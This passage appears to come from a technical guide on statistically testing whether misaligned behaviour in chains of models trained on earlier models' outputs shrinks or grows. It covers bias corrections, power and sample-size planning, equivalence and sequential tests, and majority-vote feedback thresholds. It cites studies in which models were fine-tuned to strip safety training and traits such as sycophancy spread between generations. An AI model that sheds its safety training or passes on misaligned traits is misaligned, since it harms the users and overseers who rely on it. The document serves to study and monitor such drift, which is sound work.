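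Another approach removes the floor by subtracting the scores of neighbouring rounds, then uses a still earlier score as an instrument, a variable that predicts the change in error but is unrelated to the later shocks. The best-known version, the Arellano–Bond method, uses all the available earlier scores. Instruments work badly when the multiplier is close to 1, because the earlier score then barely predicts the next change. For the British firms, the simplest such estimate was 1.23 with a standard error of 0.48, which is compatible with both biased estimates it was supposed to replace. Five rounds also allow ten instruments, which exceeds the number of lineages in most experiments, and Bonhomme notes that too many instruments create a new bias.

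The Blundell–Bond method, a popular extension of Arellano–Bond, gains precision by assuming that the starting values bear a stable relation to the long-run levels. Deliberately planting a fault breaks that assumption. In *Estimating Dynamic Panel Models*, Hausman and Pinkovskiy (2017) simulated panels with displaced starting values and found that Blundell–Bond overestimated the multiplier, with deceptively small standard errors. Arellano–Bond and their own method remained accurate. Their method calculates the bias as a function of the multiplier and solves for the multiplier that accounts for it, but the equation has several solutions, and the analyst must choose one.

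Zhang (2026), in *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters*, shows why this kind of correction can be exact. Least squares looks for the multiplier at which the leftover shocks are uncorrelated with the scores before them, after subtracting each lineage's averages. At the true multiplier the sum of those products is not zero on average but −*V* times

*(1/T)·[(T − 1) + (T − 2)a + (T − 3)a² + … + aᵀ⁻²]*

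The offset is the same for any starting error and any floor, so an analyst can remove it even from a series with two transitions. A distant start reduces the bias because it makes the fit more sensitive to *a*, so the same offset moves the estimate less. The correction works only if the shocks are equally large in every round, and it adds no information to a short series. Zhang notes that short panels of persistent series still identify the multiplier only weakly.

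*Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (Klosin, 2024) reports simulations in which correcting by formula kept standard errors about as small as those of the uncorrected fit, while instruments enlarged them. That favours formulas for experiments with few lineages. But all of these methods come from a field that works with hundreds or thousands of units, and in the forms given here they assume perfect measurement. Measurement noise adds a downward bias that Nickell's formula leaves out. Using a score from one round further back as the instrument fixes this, but requires another round of data. For five or ten lineages, simulating the whole experiment is safer than relying on any formula, and measuring the floor with control lineages is better still.

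### Rates that differ between lineages

So far all the lineages have had the same multiplier. When the multipliers differ, a pooled regression gives some lineages more weight than others. For example, suppose two invented lineages without noise both start at 10 points and have a floor of zero, but one has a multiplier of 0.8 and the other 1.2. Over five rounds, a single regression through the origin gives a multiplier of 1.13, because the growing lineage has larger errors and therefore more weight. Averaging the log slopes weights the two lineages equally and gives 0.98.

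The direction of the error depends on the method. Pesaran and Yang (2023), in *Heterogeneous Autoregressions in Short T Panel Data Models*, studied the simplest instrument-based estimator when multipliers are spread evenly within 0.5 of an average of 0.4 or 0.5. Its estimates of the average were about 0.19 to 0.20 too low, regardless of the number of units. *Forecasting with panel data* (2024) shows that forecasts from one pooled multiplier are biased when the true multipliers differ, because a unit's multiplier also affects how large its latest value is likely to be.

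A hierarchical model avoids the problem by treating each lineage's ln *a* as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation *τ*. Process noise, with standard deviation *σ* on the log scale, then adds fresh variation in every round. Suppose that the floor is zero and measurement noise is negligible. The average log change over *T* rounds differs between lineages with variance *τ*² + *σ*²/*T*, and the mean over *K* independent lineages has variance

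*τ²/K + σ²/(KT)*

More rounds reduce only the second term. With *τ* = 0.1 and *σ* = 0.2, three lineages of five rounds give a standard error of 0.077 for the average log rate. Doubling the number of rounds lowers it to 0.068, while doubling the number of lineages instead lowers it to 0.055. Even with unlimited rounds, three lineages could not get below 0.058, which is still higher than the standard error from six lineages of five rounds.

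*K* in the first term counts only lineages whose rates vary independently. If the rate depends on the starting model, the first term stays at *τ*² even with ten lineages from the same starting model. Those lineages also share any error in the starting model's score, so the team should test that model more thoroughly than the others.

The same model improves the estimates for individual lineages by pulling each one towards the group. The lineage's own rate gets a weight of

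*τ² / (τ² + σ²/T)*

and the group average gets the remainder. With the values above and five rounds, the weight is 0.56. If the group's average log rate is −0.10 and one lineage has +0.15, the combined estimate for that lineage is about +0.04, so apparent growth of 16 per cent a round becomes growth of 4 per cent.

Counts of chains can be combined in the same way. When Roe and colleagues reran chains from the original starting models, growth recurred in 25 per cent of all chains, but in 0 of 10 for luckiness and 8 of 10 for hopelessness. If, for illustration, the overall rate is given as much weight as two extra reruns, the estimates become 4 per cent for luckiness and 71 per cent for hopelessness. A larger weight would be appropriate if the traits were more alike.

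*τ* is hard to estimate. The obvious method subtracts *σ*²/*T* from the observed variance of the lineages' rates. But six rates with a standard deviation of 0.134, the expected value in this example, are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.08 to 0.33. Even if *σ* is known exactly, *τ* could then be anywhere from zero to 0.32. Panel methods designed for short series do little better. In Pesaran and Yang's simulations with 100 units, their estimator of the average multiplier worked well, but the estimated variance of the multipliers was often negative when each unit had only five observations. They also exclude multipliers above 1, which rules out growing faults. A team with a handful of lineages should therefore report its results for several plausible values of *τ*. Assuming *τ* = 0 because the data cannot rule it out would make the average look more certain than it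 is.

### Typical error and average error

When growth varies by chance, most lineages can improve while the average error over all lineages rises. Suppose the logarithm of each round's multiplier has a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.4, independently in every round. The median multiplier is e^−0.05 = 0.95, so the typical lineage loses about 5 per cent of its error a round. The average multiplier is higher, because an unlucky round adds more error than an equally lucky one removes. For a normal distribution of logarithms, it is

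*exp(mean + variance/2) = exp(−0.05 + 0.08) = 1.03*

Average error therefore grows by 3 per cent a round. The table follows lineages that start at 10 points.

| Rounds | Median error | Average error | Lineages above their starting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8 | 11.6 | 39% |
| 10 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 35% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 29% |

After ten rounds, the worst tenth of lineages account for about half the total error. A small experiment will often include none of them, so its plain average is usually too low and occasionally far too high. Estimating the mean and variance of the log changes and applying the formula gives a steadier result, but the variance due to measurement noise must be subtracted first. If the noise in each log score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the raw variance of the changes is 0.24 instead of 0.16, and average growth appears to be 7 per cent a round.

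Lasting differences between lineages can make the average error fall and then rise, even if no lineage changes its behaviour. Suppose there is no process noise, each lineage keeps the same multiplier every round, and the log multipliers have a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of *τ* = 0.1. An average error that starts at 10 points falls to 8.8 by round 5, returns to 10 by round 10 and reaches 27 by round 20, because the lineages with growing errors come to dominate the average. A team that stopped after five rounds would see both the typical and the average error falling.

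Whether the team should use the typical result or the average depends on what happens to the bad lineages. If it can reliably test every finished lineage and discard the failures, it can use the typical result to estimate roughly how often it will have to start again. If it will deploy one lineage whose faults may go unnoticed, and harm is proportional to error, it needs the average to calculate the expected harm. If harm becomes severe above some level of error, neither figure is enough, and the team needs the probability that a lineage exceeds that level.

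### The average lineage and the next one

A confidence interval for the mean rate shows how well the team knows the recipe's average behaviour. It is not a range for the next lineage, which will have its own multiplier and its own shocks. If *S* is the standard deviation of the lineages' average log rates, the standard errors are

*mean rate: S·√(1/K)*

*next lineage: S·√(1 + 1/K)*

Suppose the observed mean is −0.10 and *S* is 0.134, both over five rounds. The table gives 95 per cent intervals, converted to multipliers.

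| Lineages | Mean rate | Next lineage over five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.79 to 1.04 | 0.62 to 1.31 |
| 60 | 0.87 to 0.94 | 0.69 to 1.19 |

With 60 lineages, the team can be confident that the typical multiplier is below 1, but between a fifth and a quarter of new lineages would still end with more error than they started with. If a paper reported only the interval for the mean, a reader who plans to run the recipe once would be far too confident that error will shrink. If all the lineages came from one starting model, even the wider interval for a single new lineage covers only further successors of that model.

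### Controls and pairs

Control lineages give the floor that removes Nickell's bias. Let *dₜ* be the gap between a faulty lineage and its control. If both follow the same equation, subtracting one from the other gives

*dₜ₊₁ = a·dₜ + (shock to the faulty lineage − shock to the control)*

The gap between the lineages doesn't include the constant, even if the constant changes from round to round, so the analyst can fit the gap through the origin. This would fail if the fault changed the floor, for instance by making each model write worse training data in unrelated ways, because the gap would then level off above zero.

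Subtracting an independent control doubles the variance of the shocks. Averaging several controls reduces the extra noise, but pairing may do so more cheaply. In a pair, the faulty lineage and its control use the same prompts, the same random draws when they generate text, and the same order of training examples within each generation. A batch of prompts that happens to push error up will then tend to push it up in both. If their shocks have equal variance *V* and correlation *ρ*, the variance of the difference is

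*2V(1 − ρ)*

At *ρ* = 0.5 this equals *V*, so the gap is no noisier than a single lineage with a known floor. In practice *ρ* may be much lower, because once two models assign different probabilities to the next word, the same draw can pick different words, and the texts diverge from there. The team can estimate *ρ* from the first few pairs and stop pairing if the benefit is negligible.

The draws must still change from one generation to the next, or the same noise will recur in every generation of a pair. Each pair also needs its own draws. If every pair used the same ones, any part of a shock that failed to cancel within a pair could recur in all of them, and adding pairs would not average it away. The two members of a pair are not independent, so ten pairs give ten observations of the multiplier, not twenty.

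## How many rounds, lineages and test samples are needed

An experiment's *power* is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. If a fault shrinks by 10 per cent a round and an experiment has 80 per cent power to detect that rate, about four in five such experiments will detect the shrinkage and the rest will be inconclusive. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to choose the smallest effect they would care about, estimate the noise, and calculate the number of seeds before they start.

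### Telling a multiplier from 1

If process noise is the only noise and all lineages share one multiplier, each round of each lineage gives one independent change in the logarithm of the error. *K* lineages of *T* rounds therefore give *KT* changes, or lineage-rounds. Applying the formula for one lineage to the pooled changes gives a standard error of *σ*/√(*KT*) for ln *a*.

A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level concludes that *a* differs from 1 when the estimate of ln *a* is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that limit 80 per cent of the time, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Setting |ln *a*| equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of lineage-rounds gives

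*KT = 7.85·σ² / (ln a)²*

This is the usual formula for a test with known variance, which Chalmers' *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model* states in general form. If *σ* is 0.3, chance typically moves the error by about 30 per cent in a round. Detecting a multiplier of 0.7 then takes 6 lineage-rounds, 0.9 takes 64 and 0.95 takes 269, because halving the multiplier's distance from 1 roughly quadruples the number needed.

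Even 269 lineage-rounds can be feasible with small models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) studied how traits pass from one model to another through training data. Its 1,094 runs, each with data generation, fine-tuning and evaluation, took about 518 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards, or 28 minutes each. At that rate, 269 rounds would take about 127 GPU-hours. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who worked with larger models, calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90 per cent power, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points, but their budget covered neither.

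### When the noise is itself an estimate

A team usually has to estimate *σ* from the same lineages. The test then needs a higher cutoff than 1.96, because a chance underestimate of the noise makes a weak trend look strong. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* uses the noncentral *t*, the exact distribution for this case, to find the smallest sample that reaches the target power.

If the team can pool the changes from every round, the required lineage-rounds rise only slightly, from 6 to 8, from 64 to 66 and from 269 to 271. Calculating one slope per lineage and comparing the slopes is safer because it assumes nothing about how the noise behaves within a lineage, but it leaves fewer numbers for estimating the variance. According to NIST's *Reference Tables* (2019), the limit is 4.303 standard errors with three lineages and 2.776 with five. With five rounds per lineage, a multiplier of 0.7 then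 requires four lineages instead of two, and 0.9 requires 15 instead of 13.

A bad guess at *σ* during planning does far more damage, because the required number of lineage-rounds depends on *σ*². If the estimate of 0.3 came from three runs, NIST's tables put the true value between 0.46 and 4.86 times that, so the requirement for *a* = 0.9 could be anywhere from 14 to about 1,500. With the pilot of ten seeds that *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests, the range narrows to between 29 and 194. A team that can't repeat the experiment should plan for the upper part of that range.

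### Measurement noise and longer chains

If all the noise comes from measurement, a longer chain helps much more. The information in a lineage then grows roughly with the cube of its length, and the condition for 80 per cent power becomes

*K·T(T + 1)(T + 2)/12 ≥ 7.85·s² / (ln a)²*

With *s* = 0.3, a single lineage needs 4 rounds to detect a multiplier of 0.7, 9 rounds for 0.9 and 14 for 0.95. Under process noise of the same size, 0.9 took 64 rounds and 0.95 took 269. Collecting four times as many answers halves *s*, which reduces the rounds needed for 0.9 from 9 to 5.

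Reaching an *s* of 0.3 takes 100 independent answers when the misaligned rate is 10 per cent, and more as the rate falls.

### Lineages whose rates differ

When each lineage has its own multiplier, extra rounds eventually stop helping. Raudenbush and Liu (2001), in *Effects of Study Duration, Frequency of Observation, and Sample Size on Power*, analysed this for psychologists who follow two groups of people over time and compare their average rates of change. They show that power depends on the number of people, the size of the effect relative to the natural spread of rates, and a reliability:

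*reliability = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + error variance of one person's estimated rate)*

For lineages, reliability is the weight that a hierarchical model gives to a lineage's own rate. Measuring for longer or more often raises reliability, but never above 1, so it can increase power only up to a limit, whereas adding people has no such limit.

The main example uses a survey of adolescents' tolerance of antisocial behaviour. With 238 participants, five yearly interviews, and a programme that changes the average rate by 0.4 standard deviations, power is 0.61. Continuing for eight years instead of four raises it to 0.82, but also interviewing participants six times a year adds only 0.04. With 800 participants and the original schedule, power is 0.98. In a second example, on whether toddlers' vocabulary growth speeds up, doubling the number of children from 22 to 44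 and halving the observations of each raises power from 0.54 to 0.79.

For lineages with *τ* = 0.1 and *σ* = 0.3, detecting an average multiplier of 0.9 takes 20 lineages of five rounds each. With fewer than eight lineages, no number of rounds is enough. Adding rounds helps less here than in the psychologists' studies. Raudenbush and Liu assume that scores scatter independently around each person's line, but process noise accumulates, so a longer lineage also drifts further from its line. They also warn that their gains from longer studies depend on change staying linear outside the ages observed.

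### A planning table

The table gives the multiplier closest to 1 that each design detects with 80 per cent power. The corresponding multiplier for growth is the reciprocal, so a design that detects 0.80 also detects 1.25.

| Rounds | Lineages | *σ* = 0.3, 100 answers | *σ* = 0.3, 400 answers | *σ* = 0.1, 100 answers | *σ* = 0.1, 400 answers | *σ* = 0.3, *τ* = 0.1, 400 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
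| 5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 | – |
| 5 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 | – |
| 10 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 | – |
| 20 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

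"Answers" means the number of independent answers per generation, with a misaligned rate that stays near 10 per cent. The calculation assumes a floor of zero, known noise sizes and the best possible state-space fit, so it is optimistic, especially for four lineages or fewer. All lineages share one multiplier except in the last column, which has gaps because the average of several different multipliers cannot be estimated from one lineage.

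Quadrupling the number of answers makes almost no difference when *σ* = 0.3, but a large difference when *σ* = 0.1 and there are five rounds. If rates differ, 16 lineages of five rounds do better than four lineages of 20 rounds, although both designs train 80 models after the starting ones.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a round of training and a starting model each cost one unit, and 100 test answers cost 0.05. Four lineages of five rounds with 100 answers per generation then cost 25.2 units. With another 25.2 units, the team could add four lineages, add six rounds to each existing lineage, or collect 2,200 answers per generation instead of 100. The table gives the standard error of the average log rate under each plan.

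| Plan | *σ* = 0.3, *τ* = 0.1 | *σ* = 0.3, *τ* = 0 | *σ* = 0.05, *τ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 4 lineages, 5 rounds, 100 answers | 0.092 | 0.077 | 0.038 |
| 8 lineages | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.027 |
| 11 rounds | 0.069 | 0.048 | 0.015 |
| 2,200 answers | 0.084 | 0.068 | 0.014 |

More lineages are the best purchase when rates differ, and more rounds when training is noisy but the rate is common to all. More answers come first, narrowly, when training is nearly repeatable. (The 2,200 answers have to come from many different prompts, or most of that benefit disappears.)

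Raudenbush and Liu suggest attaching costs to duration, frequency and sample size and then choosing the best combination. For lineages with negligible measurement noise, the calculation is short. If a starting model costs *c₀* and a round costs *c*, a fixed budget pays for a number of lineages proportional to 1/(*c₀* + *cT*). Minimising (*τ*² + *σ*²/*T*)(*c₀* + *cT*) gives the best length:

*T = (σ/τ)·√(c₀/c)*

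With *σ* = 0.3 and *τ* = 0.1, this is three rounds if a starting model uses as much of the budget as a round, and six if it uses four times as much. The formula assumes a constant rate, which is hard to test with a three-round chain, so a team would be wise to run at least a few lineages for longer.

Adding lineages also takes less calendar time than adding rounds, because lineages can run in parallel and each round has to wait for the previous one. The subliminal-learning study ran up to seven jobs at once.

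With more compute, Roe and colleagues would have used more questions, more samples of each and a stronger judge, which would make the scores represent each trait better. For estimating growth rates, more lineages might have helped more, because reruns of the same chain often ended differently.

When process noise dominates, the estimated rate depends mostly on the first and last scores, so those two generations should get the largest tests. Smaller tests of the generations in between can show whether the rate holds steady.

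### Showing that an error is stable

A non-significant difference from 1 does not show that the error is stable. With *σ* = 0.3, a single five-round lineage would miss growth of 10 per cent a round about 89 per cent of the time, even with perfect measurement. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, say that mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no effect is among the most widespread misreadings in science. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, nearly always based on a non-significant result.

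No experiment can show that *a* is exactly 1, but one can show that it is close enough. In an equivalence test, the team chooses a margin *m* before seeing the data and runs two one-sided tests, one against *a* ≥ *m* and the other against *a* ≤ 1/*m*. If it rejects both at the 5 per cent level, it can call the error stable to within that margin. The same rule in another form is that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval must lie between 1/*m* and *m*. (The interval is 90 per cent because each test puts 5 per cent at one end.)

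Tomek and colleagues say that the margin should depend on the consequences of acting on the result. For a lineage, the consequences depend on how many generations will follow. Growth of 2 per cent a round sounds negligible, but over fifty rounds it multiplies the error by 2.7. If the team plans *H* more generations and can accept an error up to *F* times its present size, the margin is

*m = F^(1/H)*

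For *F* = 2, this is 1.149 for five more generations, 1.072 for ten and 1.014 for fifty. Drug regulators treat two versions of a medicine as equivalent if the 90 per cent interval for the ratio of their effects in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. That margin suits a single comparison but would be useless as a margin per round, since an error that grows by a factor of 1.25 each round triples in five rounds.

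Lakens also gives a sample-size formula. For one set of lineages with a true multiplier of 1 and 80 per cent power, it becomes

*KT = (1.645 + 1.282)²·σ² / (ln m)²*

With *σ* = 0.3 and *F* = 2, the team needs 41 lineage-rounds to plan five more generations, 161 to plan ten and 4,011 to plan fifty, because the requirement grows with the square of the number of generations. At 28 minutes a round, 4,011 lineage-rounds would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, even for small models.

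If the team does not mind the error shrinking, it needs only the test against *a* ≥ *m*, which cuts the requirement for ten generations from 161 to 116. In the earlier illustration of six five-round lineages with an average log rate of −0.10, the 95 per cent interval for the multiplier is 0.79 to 1.04. This includes 1, so the team has not shown that the error shrinks. The 90 per cent interval, 0.81 to 1.01, extends too low to show stability over ten generations, which would require it to lie between 0.933 and 1.072. But if the rate stays constant, the 90 per cent interval rules out growth fast enough to double the typical error in ten generations, which may be enough for the team to decide whether to continue.

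A result can also be statistically significant but negligible. An interval from 1.002 to 1.012 for the per-round growth factor shows that the error is growing, but by at most 13 per cent over ten rounds. Over a hundred rounds, growth at the upper end would more than triple the error.

### Checking after every round

Testing each new model and stopping as soon as the trend looks clear makes a false alarm more likely, because each check can produce one. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, reports that an uncorrected 5 per cent test gives a false alarm in 14.2 per cent of experiments after five equally spaced checks and in 37.4 per cent after a hundred. These figures assume that each stage adds independent data, as each round does when all the noise is process noise. In that case, if a lineage's error is stable, there is about a one-in-seven chance that it will appear to shrink or grow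 significantly at some point in the first five rounds.

Sequential tests keep repeated checks from inflating the false-alarm rate by setting a stricter limit at each check than a single test would use. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes an early example from medical trials. McPherson showed that ten uncorrected checks raise the false-alarm rate to nearly 20 per cent, and that a threshold of 1.07 per cent at each check brings it back to 5 per cent. For three checks, the Pocock method sets the limit at 2.289 standard errors each time, while the O'Brien–Fleming method lowers it from 3.471 to 2.454 and then 2.004.

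Suppose a team with four lineages and *σ* = 0.3 checks for growth after 5, 10 and 15 rounds. With Pocock's limits, it would declare growth if the estimated multiplier exceeded 1.17, 1.11 or 1.09 at those checks. With O'Brien and Fleming's limits, the thresholds would be 1.26, 1.12 and 1.08. Pocock's limits detect rapid growth sooner, while O'Brien and Fleming's keep more power for the last check, where an uncorrected test would also require 1.08.

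Stopping early usually reduces the number of samples needed. In one example from *Sequential Analysis*, a study with a single final analysis needs 172 participants. With two checks and Pocock-style limits, it needs up to 190, but only 132 on average if the effect is as large as expected. With O'Brien–Fleming limits, the maximum stays close to 172 and the average is 149. Alpha spending lets researchers change the number and timing of checks during the study, as long as the results so far don't influence when they look. This would suit a team whose training runs finish at unpredictable times.

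A team can also stop because the trend looks flat. If it then calls the error stable, it has in effect run an equivalence test, so it needs a margin and a limit on the chance of missing growth beyond that margin.

Early stopping also exaggerates the estimate. If the true multiplier is 1.10 and Pocock's limit stops the four lineages at the first check, the reported multiplier will be at least 1.17. The team can correct for this, or use the figure only to justify stopping and estimate the rate from other lineages.

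### A test for checking at any time

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a test that needs no schedule of checks. It works like a series of bets against the claim that two models behave alike:

1. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Both models answer the same batch of prompts, and a judge scores the answers.
3. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, bets on how the two sets of scores will differ. The wealth rises if it is right and falls if it is wrong.
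4. The test declares a change when the wealth reaches 20.

If the models behave alike, no betting strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the winnings *ever* reach 20 times the starting stake is at most one in twenty. The team can therefore check the winnings after every batch. Dividing the winnings by a fixed amount each time allows for small differences between the models.

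Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and tested the resulting models for toxic answers. With up to 2,000 samples, their test detected almost 80 per cent of changes even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. When nothing had changed, it gave false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time.

That guarantee applies to two fixed models and does not cover process noise. A retrained model will usually differ a little from its parent even if *a* = 1, and with enough prompts a test without tolerance will find the difference. To test the multiplier, the team has to bet on the changes between rounds. As an illustration, let *x* be one round's change in log error, with *σ* = 0.3, and let the bet be on growth of 10 per cent a round. The wealth is then multiplied by

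*exp[(ln 1.1/σ²)·(x − ½ ln 1.1)]*

A rise of 0.4 in log error multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and a fall of 0.3 multiplies it by 0.69. If the error really grows by 10 per cent a round, the wealth reaches 20 after a little over 60 lineage-rounds on average. A one-sided test with a single final check needs 62 lineage-rounds for 80 per cent power, so being able to stop at any time requires little extra data here. But the guarantee fails if the team underestimates *σ*.

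### The costs of wrong verdicts

If a team wrongly concludes that alignment error is shrinking, it keeps training while the error grows. If it wrongly concludes that the error is growing, it abandons a recipe that would have improved the model and has to find another way to remove the error. The first mistake usually does more harm, and the difference increases with the number of rounds.

Suppose the error is 10 points and the true multiplier is either 0.9 or 1.1. After ten more rounds, the error would fall to 3.5 or rise to 25.9. Stopping now would therefore forgo 6.5 points of improvement if the multiplier is 0.9, and continuing would add 15.9 points of error if it is 1.1. Over twenty rounds, the forgone improvement would be 8.8 points and the added error 57.3. The forgone improvement can never exceed the initial 10 points, but the added error can be several times that.

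If harm is proportional to error, the team should continue only if

*probability of growth < cost of stopping wrongly / (cost of stopping wrongly + cost of continuing wrongly)*

This gives a limit of 29 per cent for a plan of ten rounds and 13 per cent for one of twenty. The limit can be higher if the team tests every generation and keeps the old weights, because it can then go back, and continuing wrongly may waste only a few rounds. It should be lower if the models are already in use or the fault could impair the tests, because going back may then be impossible or come too late.

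The usual test of *a* = 1 puts the burden of proof in the wrong place for this decision. A team that continues unless it finds significant growth will continue most often when its experiment is weakest. If the team instead needs evidence against growth beyond the margin before it continues, a small experiment will not be enough to justify continuing.

### The probability that the error is shrinking

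The rule above needs a probability of growth, which neither a *p*-value nor a confidence interval supplies. A Bayesian analysis does. Let the prior for ln *a* be a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation *q*, and let the lineages give an estimate *x* with standard error *e*. The updated distribution is also normal, with

*mean = x·q²/(q² + e²)*

*variance = q²e²/(q² + e²)*

The probability that *a* is below 1 is the share of this distribution below zero. For the six lineages with *x* = −0.10 and *e* = 0.055, this probability is 95 per cent if *q* = 0.1 and 89 per cent if *q* = 0.05. The probability of growth is therefore 5 or 11 per cent, and both are low enough to continue for twenty rounds under the limit above.

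The same distribution gives a probability for each of the three verdicts. With the margin for ten generations, the results are:

| Prior standard deviation *q* | Shrinking (*a* below 0.933) | Stable (0.933 to 1.072) | Growing (*a* above 1.072) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 44% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 26% | 74% | 0.1% |

Whether "shrinking" or "stable" is more likely depends on the prior, but rapid growth is very improbable under both priors. This evidence is enough for a team that only wants to avoid rapid growth, but not for one that relies on further rounds to remove the fault.

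A long plan can be unsafe even when the probability of shrinkage is high. If *q* = 0.1 and we ignore new process noise, the expected error is 0.52 times its present size after ten more rounds and 0.38 times after fifty, but 47 times after a hundred, because the cases with growing error then dominate the average.

Repeated checks also raise the false alarm rate when the team uses Bayesian probabilities. With a very vague prior, stopping when the probability of growth or of shrinkage passes 97.5 per cent is the same as using the uncorrected 5 per cent test, and five checks again give a false alarm in 14 per cent of stable lineages. A prior concentrated near 1 reduces false alarms by pulling early estimates towards no change, but the team should simulate its whole stopping rule on stable lineages to measure the reduction.

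## When the rate is not constant: thresholds, saturation and hidden components

The sample sizes and probabilities of growth calculated so far assume that one multiplier applies to every round and every size of error. If the multiplier depends on the size of the error, a lineage can look stable for several rounds and then improve or deteriorate quickly. If a lineage starts near a threshold between shrinkage and growth, its early rounds give little sign of which will happen.

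### A vote among three answers

Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer with probability *p*. For each training question, a team samples three answers, takes the kind that at least two of them share, and trains the next model to answer that way. Two or three of the answers are misaligned with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, so if the next model copies the majority exactly, its misaligned share is

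*pₜ₊₁ = pₜ²(3 − 2pₜ)*

A misaligned share of 0, 50 or 100 per cent stays the same from one generation to the next. Any other share falls towards zero if it starts below 50 per cent and rises symmetrically towards 100 if it starts above. The table gives the misaligned percentage for four starting points.

| Round | Start at 45 | Start at 49 | Start at 51 | Start at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
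| 1 | 42.5 | 48.5 | 51.5 | 57.5 |
| 2 | 38.9 | 47.8 | 52.2 | 61.1 |
| 3 | 33.6 | 46.6 | 53.4 | 66.4 |
| 4 | 26.3 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 73.7 |
| 5 | 17.1 | 42.5 | 57.5 | 82.9 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 38.8 | 61.2 | 92.3 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 33.4 | 66.6 | 98.3 |

The two middle lineages are heading for opposite ends of the scale, but after three rounds each has moved only 2.4 points. The difference between two tests of 400 answers has a standard error of 3.5 points at this level, so both lineages would look stable. Near the threshold, a lineage's distance from it grows quickly, by a factor of 1.5 per round, but a one-point distance still takes several rounds to grow large enough to detect.

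A constant multiplier predicts poorly even when the direction is clear. The lineage that starts at 45 per cent has a multiplier of 0.94 in the first round, 0.65 in the fifth and 0.22 in the seventh. The endpoint ratio for the first three rounds is 0.91 per round, which gives a prediction of 23 per cent at round 7, but the true figure is 1.7 per cent.

Process noise matters most close to the threshold, because later rounds magnify it. If the noise is 3 points per round and the formula is treated as a straight line near 50 per cent, a lineage that starts at 45 per cent has about a 3 per cent chance of ending up fully misaligned, and one that starts at 48 per cent has a 23 per cent chance. Reruns from one starting model near the threshold would therefore split into two groups. The sycophancy chain that grew again in five of Roe and colleagues' ten reruns could have started near a threshold,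 although ordinary process noise alone could also produce an even split.

### Majority votes in real training

In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each unlabelled question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which training makes a wrong answer more likely once it wins the vote, so it wins the next vote by more. The share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. The errors in these experiments are wrong answers to maths or science questions, not misaligned behaviour, but the feedback has the same form.

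Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways for a vote to be wrong. The sampled majority can differ by chance from the model's most likely answer, or the most likely answer can itself be wrong. If there are two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.5 + *γ*, a vote among *m* samples is wrong with probability at most

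*exp(−2mγ²)*

With 33 samples, the majority vote is wrong in at most 7 per cent of cases if each sample is right 70 per cent of the time, but in at least 93 per cent if each is right only 30 per cent of the time. Adding samples therefore makes the vote more accurate when each sample is usually right and less accurate when each is usually wrong. In the voting formula above, going from 3 answers to 33 raises the growth factor near the threshold from 1.5 to 4.6. Strong agreement is not evidence that the majority is right, because samples can agree just as strongly on a wrong answer.

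Each question has its own *p*, and averaging over questions can make a threshold look like a floor. Suppose the three-answer vote acts separately on each question, and a model is initially wrong 30 per cent of the time on three fifths of the questions and 70 per cent of the time on the rest. Over three rounds, its average error falls from 46.0 to 44.3, 42.4 and 40.8 per cent, approaching 40 per cent, the share of harder questions. Error on those questions rises from 70 to 96 per cent over the same rounds, but a standard fit to the average would show contraction to a floor of 40 per cent.

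In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, average starting accuracy poorly predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall. Majority-vote training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on a set of competition problems from 22.0 to 33.6 per cent. On the maths part of MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge, the same model's accuracy started higher, at 39.5 per cent, and fell to 10.9. Accuracy can rise from 22 per cent because wrong answers to an open-ended question are often scattered, so the right answer can be the most common even if it makes up less than half of the total. Across five models and six tests, 3 of the 30 majority-vote runs collapsed before the end.

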